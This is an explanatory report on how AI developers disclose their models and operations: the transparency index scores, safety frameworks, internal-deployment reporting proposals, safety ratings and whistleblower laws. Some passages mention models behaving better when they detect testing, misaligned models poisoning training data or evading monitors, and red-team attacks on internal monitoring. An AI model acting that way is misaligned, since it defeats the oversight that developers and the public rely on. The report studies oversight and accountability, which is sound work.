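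In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Most of the best-known developers were in between: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models.

The average company earned these shares of the available points:

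| Topic | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26% |
| Impact, including who the customers are | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
| Release, including terms of use and change logs | 69% |
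| Safeguards for customers and other developers | 75% |

Companies have scored poorly on training data in every edition. Many have signed deals to license text from publishers, but only IBM disclosed which licensed sources it used. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose how much compute went into the final training run, and Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. Six, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design.

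Developers are much more willing to publish test results. Twelve of the 13 disclosed evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlap with the training data, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions may do well by remembering the answers.

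Results on risk are rarer. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Three disclosed whether the safeguards they trained into their models work. Developers have a commercial incentive to publish good scores on coding tests, which help sell a model, but a bad result on a safety test could help someone sue them. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing what they trained their models on.

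Incentives can't fully explain how much companies disclose, because companies in the same industry disclose such different amounts. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that most of the variation depends on how much each company cares about transparency. They also suggest that business customers demand more information than consumers do, because a company that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on that model's risks. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses.

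IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure. It says its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run. A leading model costs far more, and its developer has more to lose if competitors learn how it was built. IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so without greater harm to their business.

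### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The average dropped by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and Stanford HAI announced the results as a decline in transparency. Its article mentions that the criteria had changed. The list of companies had also changed, which alone accounts for most of the drop.

The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points. Roughly another 3 points of the overall drop come from the loss of five companies that had scored above average in 2024. The remaining 8 or so come from the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. It is not known how those four would have scored a year earlier, so their addition is not evidence of a decline.

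Even the 6 points are hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, making several stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for almost any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same sentence in both years could therefore lose the point without becoming more secretive. Other changes relaxed the requirements, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

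The average for the nine also combines very different results. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that seven scores fell and two rose. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than 10 each. IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Without Mistral and Meta, the average would have risen slightly.

The best evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing a particular fact, because this does not depend on how anyone counts points. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

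- AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In 2025 it gave no figure. It also stopped disclosing training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its rules, and how it warns, suspends or bans them. The card for o3, the model scored in 2025, has much less on this.
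- Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, such as help with terrorism and unqualified medical advice. It published no such list for Llama 4.

Mistral's drop is harder to interpret because the company was scored on an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so some of the drop reflects a change in what it sells.

Some developers also released documents late or not at all. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, including an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, but no technical report. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model. Stanford HAI writes that this led British lawmakers to question Google about its public commitments to release such documents. When documentation is late, customers have to decide whether to use a model before they can read about its risks, and many will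 already depend on the model by the time the documentation appears.

Developers also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers approached a somewhat different set of companies in 2025, but even among the nine that had written reports the year before, two did not do so again.

This is good evidence that several of the largest developers disclosed less about their 2025 models than about earlier ones, but it does not support a fall of 17 points across the industry. The trend also depends on the starting year. The average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, even though Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most transparent of the six to the two least transparent.

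Stanford does not seem to have published a 2026 edition yet. The latest scores are for models that were companies' flagships in May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, so they do not reflect the much longer system cards of 2026. Wan and colleagues expected developers to be more open about training data in the next edition, because European law now requires them to publish a summary of it.

### What the scores leave out

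The researchers check whether an answer is specific enough to earn a point, but not whether it is true. Writer gets the point for reporting that its model cost $7–8 million to build, and nobody from the index looks at its accounts. The companies review the final reports before publication, which helps to catch misunderstandings but would not catch a lie. Verifying a disclosure requires other methods, such as audits.

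A high score does not mean that a model is safe, because a company earns the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones. Every indicator also counts equally, so publishing a change log earns as much as disclosing the amount of compute used for training. All 13 companies published a change log and terms of use, so even xAI and Midjourney got some of their 14 points for documents that most software companies publish.

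Companies can also learn what the scorers want. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers copied the format of the samples. This made IBM's answers clearer and easier to compare, but some of its lead may come from filling in the form more carefully. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and they say these had no effect on the scores.

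The index covers only public information. A developer that gives a regulator a confidential report on its model's dangerous abilities gets no credit for the contents, even though the regulator may be the reader best able to use them.

The scores also don't show whether anyone uses what companies publish. This is a practical problem because the 2026 system cards are so long. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer, who reads these cards whenever a major model comes out, skipped parts of this one.

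## What do developers disclose about their own operations?

AI developers disclose their operations mainly by publishing safety frameworks, rules for how their models should behave, and descriptions of who governs the company. In 2026 OpenAI also published figures on how much of its research is done by AI agents.

These facts matter because two companies can get the same test result and act differently on it. Suppose each finds that its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. One company's safety committee can block the release, while the other's can only give advice, which a chief executive worried about a competitor's launch can overrule. Both companies could publish identical scores in their system cards. To predict what they will do, an outsider needs to know who decides and what result would stop a release. It also helps to know how each company uses its unreleased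 models and how much it spends on safety, because an understaffed team may never find the problem.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

A safety framework typically explains which severe risks a company looks for, what findings would require stronger safeguards, and who is responsible. California now requires the largest developers to publish one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, rates AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the nine companies covered in July, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not.

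The experts who graded the companies complained that frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz had the same objection to Anthropic's decision on biological risk in November.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and recent revisions have expanded some commitments and weakened others. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, but the reviewers found that it had also, in effect, voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions. Anthropic once committed to pausing unilaterally if necessary, but Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits it only to considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The reviewers found that OpenAI and Meta had weakened their commitments too. Axios' *AI companies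 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

One argument for a conditional pledge is that a careful company that stops alone may just give the lead to a careless one. The reviewers answer that if every company waits for the others, no company ever has to stop. Outsiders can debate this only because the companies published both their old and new pledges. A company that never published a pledge, such as Mistral, can't be criticized for weakening one.

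Companies that publish a framework may not have fully implemented it. When the institute asked companies about their progress, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework. The other three companies that had frameworks and answered the survey said implementation was either in progress or mostly done. xAI did not respond.

### Rules for model behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by the company, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of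 its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and although they may not always behave that way, it helps people work out what has gone wrong. If ChatGPT refuses a harmless request, a user can check whether OpenAI intended the refusal, then dispute the policy if it did or report a fault if it didn't. The new version may make this harder in some cases. Anyone can check whether a model broke a specific formatting rule, but reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer showed enough care.

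Some developers also publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompt and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only a specification, and xAI published some system prompts. The other six published neither.

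### Who can stop a release, and what safety work costs

The most important fact about a company's governance is who can block a decision. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the reviewers want the company to remove that power. They note that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's does not define who decides, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They credit Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and for committing to outside reviews.

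The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, because the company hasn't made this clear. OpenAI's rule is easier to criticise because OpenAI published it, so a company that discloses an awkward fact can look worse than one that stays vague.

Developers disclose much less about what they spend on safety. The institute's survey asked for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety research team. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named or described their teams without giving numbers, and the only figure any company gave was "10+". OpenAI did mention funding from its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", and in March 2026 promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. But this includes medical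 research and support for outside groups, so it does not show how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

### How much of the research AI does

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which measures how its researchers use AI agents to build new AI. The company wants the public to be able to follow its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. It argues that people need information about how quickly the technology is changing inside the laboratories, as well as about particular risks and incidents.

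Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than humans. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, and did very little high-level planning.

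In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which separates research inputs, such as agents and staff time, from outputs. OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

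In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures are compatible with that announcement, but someone who read only the announcement might not guess that agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon.

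OpenAI acknowledges the limits of these measures. It is hard to know from the number of lines of code how much they advance the research. Researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. To estimate success rates for the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge the results and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published rates are too high. OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a human to step in at least once.

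The September report also shows what happened when OpenAI restricted its own research. In July, after the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions moved most of the work to other models instead of stopping it. Anyone proposing to pause a single dangerous model would want to know this, and could not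 have learned it from a system card.

### What developers could report about internal deployment

OpenAI chose which figures to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper by researchers at MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, proposes a list of disclosures that every frontier developor could use. The list covers models that do "privileged" work, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure. It includes models that are also available to the public, because the criterion is a model's access inside the company.

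That access creates risks that customers' use does not. A misaligned or hacked model could distort safety research, hide flaws in the company's code or poison the data that trains the next model. Outsiders can help find weaknesses if the company lets them look. David Rein of the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

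The paper's list includes these questions:

| Category | What developers should report | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research and coding; the share of in-house computing for running models that goes to privileged work | How far ahead the internal models are, and how fast research is speeding up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How much damage a model could do before anyone noticed |
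| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether testers tried to fool the monitors; results of tests for misalignment | Whether the safeguards would work against a model that tried to evade them |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; roughly how many people have access; how it responds to worrying behaviour | Whether a few insiders could misuse the models, and whether the company has a plan |

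If a company won't report everything, the paper recommends starting with four items: the behaviour it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal and public models differ in ability, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that humans review. The paper describes these as useful and easy to disclose, but notes that the figure for human review could expose gaps in oversight and might belong in a private report.

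Developers would publish a summary, redacted where necessary, and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a company could tell the public that it monitors its agents but explain how only to a regulator, since those details could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the monitor. Companies would report after any significant change in how they use their models, and at least every 90 days. Many now publish information about internal use in system cards, if at all, which ties it to product releases, and a model can do a lot of research between releases.

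A significant change is hard to define. The paper favours a proposal that a developer report when something, such as a jump in the model's abilities, invalidates its earlier argument that internal use is safe. This would spare companies writing long reports when little has changed. However, it relies on the developer to notice and admit the change, and frequent changes could lead to rushed reports.

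Some companies already disclose part of how they oversee internal use of their models. Anthropic reported that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely in-house. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI monitor reviews its standard internal coding agents, including their written reasoning and actions. It also said that outside safety testing of its flagship model had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the results could inform the decision to release the model but not the decision to let staff start using it. Another company said it has formal rules for internal use, but that they are less strict than its rules for release.

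### Could disclosure lower standards or feed a race?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that developers could treat its list as a ceiling, answering the questions and feeling no need to do more. It responds that the list is incomplete and that others should improve it, which would hardly restrain a company looking for an excuse. For example, the paper recommends two benchmarks of AI research and coding, but notes that the best models may soon score too high for the results to be informative. A company could keep reporting those scores long after that point. Somebody would have to update the questions, and a regulator is better placed than researchers to insist on this.

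According to the paper, a company that must disclose bad findings has a reason not to look for them, and a company that can see a competitor's weak safeguards may decide its own are good enough.

Reports could also intensify a race between developers. If a company learns that a competitor has suddenly moved much of its computing power to automated research, it may hurry to do the same. The paper considers this risk minimal overall because regulators and evaluators could oversee developers better, but that seems unlikely to reassure a competitor who reads the public version. More practically, the paper suggests giving sensitive figures on computing power only to regulators or to evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

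A disclosure's effect on competitors depends on what it reveals. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that evidence of a competitor's caution weakens the pressure to cut corners, and a report on human review or monitoring could provide that evidence. Competitors could feel more pressure if a company reports that agents now work three times as many hours as its staff. OpenAI has already published that figure, so competitors have it. The benefit is that governments and the public have it too, and they have few other ways to find out how fast AI research is speeding up. That seems a good reason to publish broad trends and keep the detailed allocation of computing power confidential.

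OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers. A report sent only to the government could include figures that would alarm competitors, but the public would have to trust officials to act on them.

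### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+ in July 2026. These are the overall grades and the three that bear most directly on how companies run themselves and what they disclose:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
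| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts in AI and governance then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. They used fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against each other, but could decide how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

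Every company except Meta got a better grade for sharing information than it got overall. Companies are apparently more willing to describe their safety practices than to adopt practices that satisfy the reviewers. Anthropic got a B+, but it scored only 46 out of 100 on Stanford's 2025 index, which suggests that it is not open about everything.

The category names can mislead. Three of the four governance indicators cover whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey, what position it takes on AI laws, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that publishes a great deal could therefore still lose marks for its positions on AI policy.

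Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its drop from the C+ it received the previous winter could reflect a tiny change in its score. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true and often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely discloses little about them. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI published its research figures and revised its Model Spec.

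## What do employees know, and what may they reveal?

Employees of AI developers often learn about safety problems long before the public does. Since January 2026, California law has protected those who report certain dangers or legal violations to managers or the authorities, but it does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press.

The 2020 definition of transparency includes insiders partly because they can act as a check on their employer. Brundage and colleagues argue that staff can catch unsafe practices only if they know what the organisation is working on, feel able to raise concerns and have managers who take those concerns seriously. They cite Boeing, two of whose 737 Max aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In June 2018, before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned that overworked staff were making mistakes and urged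 his superiors to stop production, but they continued. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to flight-control software, so stopping the factory might not have prevented them, but Pierson's case shows that managers may not act on a well-informed employee's warning.

A warning may require someone to learn of a problem, report it inside the company and, if nothing changes, take it to a regulator or the public.

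### What staff can find out

Developers limit which employees can see model weights and research secrets, because a spy or a disgruntled employee could steal them. The same limits reduce the number of people who might notice a problem. Suppose one team finds that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, and another team writes the safety report for the launch. If the second team never sees the finding, it could write a misleading report without knowing it. OpenAI's rules let staff ask for a summary of a model's test results, but this helps only if staff know there is something to ask about.

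California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives companies a reason to tell their staff more, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. A developer must tell the state within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and an employee who reasonably believes it has not done so may go to the authorities. A company that tells its staff it has filed the report avoids needless complaints.

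### Reporting a problem inside the company

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The channel is open to "covered employees", the law's term for those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

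The developer must give monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses. Directors therefore learn about concerns that executives might prefer to keep from them.

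LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify the author of an anonymous complaint, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel. If only a dozen people worked on a test, a complaint about it narrows the possible authors to those 12. The law does not explicitly forbid companies to try to identify the author. It also requires the reporting process to be "reasonable" without specifying who should run it, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

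An employee needs only good faith to submit a report through the channel, but SB 53's protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. Someone who honestly misreads a log could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then lose their job without a remedy under that provision. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that a good-faith standard throughout would be simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

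### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Contracts can stop employees from taking a concern outside the company. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal company information, and nearly every technology company has good reasons to want one. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and relies only on public facts.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

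Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That answered only part of the complaint, because a threat can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law. They asked AI companies to:

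- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee may misjudge the danger, and nobody can take back a leak that explains how to get around a model's safeguards. The signatories agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but argued that employees should remain free to go public until then.

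### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 met some of the letter's demands. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making such a report to California's Attorney General. Their colleagues rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which gives them less protection.

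| | Covered employees under SB 53 | All employees under the older law |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of any law, including SB 53 |
| Who may receive the report | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager with authority over them, another employee who can investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry |
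| What they must believe | They have reasonable cause to believe it | They have reasonable cause to believe it |

*Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

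A danger to 40 people does not qualify, whereas LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law can cover significant harm to even one person. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out does not qualify either, however large. An employee who finds that a model is unusually good at helping criminals break into banks may therefore have to find some other violation to report. The threshold is also hard to apply to new risks, because an employee can seldom estimate how many people a flaw might kill. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from coming forward.

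If a company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Employees who win under SB 53 can also recover their lawyers' fees. The lawsuit is a more serious deterrent than the state's own penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer takes in that much revenue in under 11 minutes.

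Even a protected report may not lead to action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. State agencies will also need technical experts to judge what employees tell them.

### Who the law leaves out

Critics complain that late amendments left most staff and contractors without SB 53's new protections. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An early draft on LegiPlex, a database of legislation, would have opened the anonymous channel to any employee. But under that draft the danger had to threaten more than 100 people, compared with more than 50 in the final law.

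The exclusion of contractors matters because developers often hire them for red teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who gets past a model's safeguards may understand the danger better than any employee, yet have no protection if the company ends their contract for reporting it. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they should count as an employee, but they would not know before reporting whether the court would agree.

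The case for the narrower law is that the people responsible for managing these risks are best placed to assess them, so their reports will be better informed. The law may also protect more people than it appears to, including everyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections fall short as written but the state could largely fix this by interpreting them generously.

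Defenders can also point out that every employee may report a violation of SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. If a company claims it tested a model for help with biological weapons, and an engineer outside the safety team knows it did not, the engineer may tell the Attorney General. This protection is substantial, but it does not help when a company honestly describes inadequate safeguards. An expert on the safety team is more likely to recognise that problem, but an engineer who sees it needs protection just as much. Allowing more people to report would probably also bring in more mistaken reports, but the reasonable-cause standard already exists to deal with those.

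### Europe and Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI. The directive has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission had already opened an online channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office in November 2025.

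The directive also protects people who go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the violation poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Its main limit is that it doesn't cover dangers that involve no violation of EU law. This matters less for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger could itself be a violation. But European law probably gives little practical help to an employee fired in San Francisco.

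In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and contracts could not waive their rights. The bill had not become law by January 2026, when CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, described federal proposals as stalled.

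| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers dangers that break no law | Catastrophic ones, for covered employees | No | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Protects going public | Not expressly | Under conditions | Not expressly |

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher on the main stage of model training, resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X that more than 100 million people saw overnight, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said that private companies should not make such decisions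 alone. He also said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private.

According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Anthropic's staff were franker. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, while Amodei had just published an essay arguing for a controlled pace without halting training.

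David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), led the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that those failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He wanted AI laboratories to be run as rigorously as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

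Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the three had also posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. There is no public evidence that they were fired for those posts, or that Robinson's departure was connected to the dismissals.

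OpenAI did not reveal what the researchers had shared or with whom. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, objected to this in comments carried in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that whether the dismissals were justified depended heavily on the type of information shared. Most companies would also have dismissed the researchers if they had passed on details of an unreleased model's design, but the dismissals look much worse if they passed on evidence of a danger that managers had ignored. Either way, SB 53 does not list outside safety organisations among its recipients.

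### What such testimony can establish

Former employees can give good evidence about what they saw and heard. Coxon's claim about private fears concerns something he could observe, and colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported it at some risk to themselves. Hubinger's reply is even stronger evidence because he described his own views and field of work. It shows that worries about extinction also existed inside the company.

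The same testimony is much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and agreement among colleagues adds less than it seems to, since they read the same research and talk to each other every day. Coxon also offers little evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had worked there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later.

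Some online readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold or have sold. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity there would have vested, so he gave up money and could no longer profit from making its technology sound powerful. He still held equity in OpenAI. Financial interests are worth knowing about, but they do not settle whether a claim is true. Equity could lead someone to exaggerate a model's power or to keep quiet about its faults.

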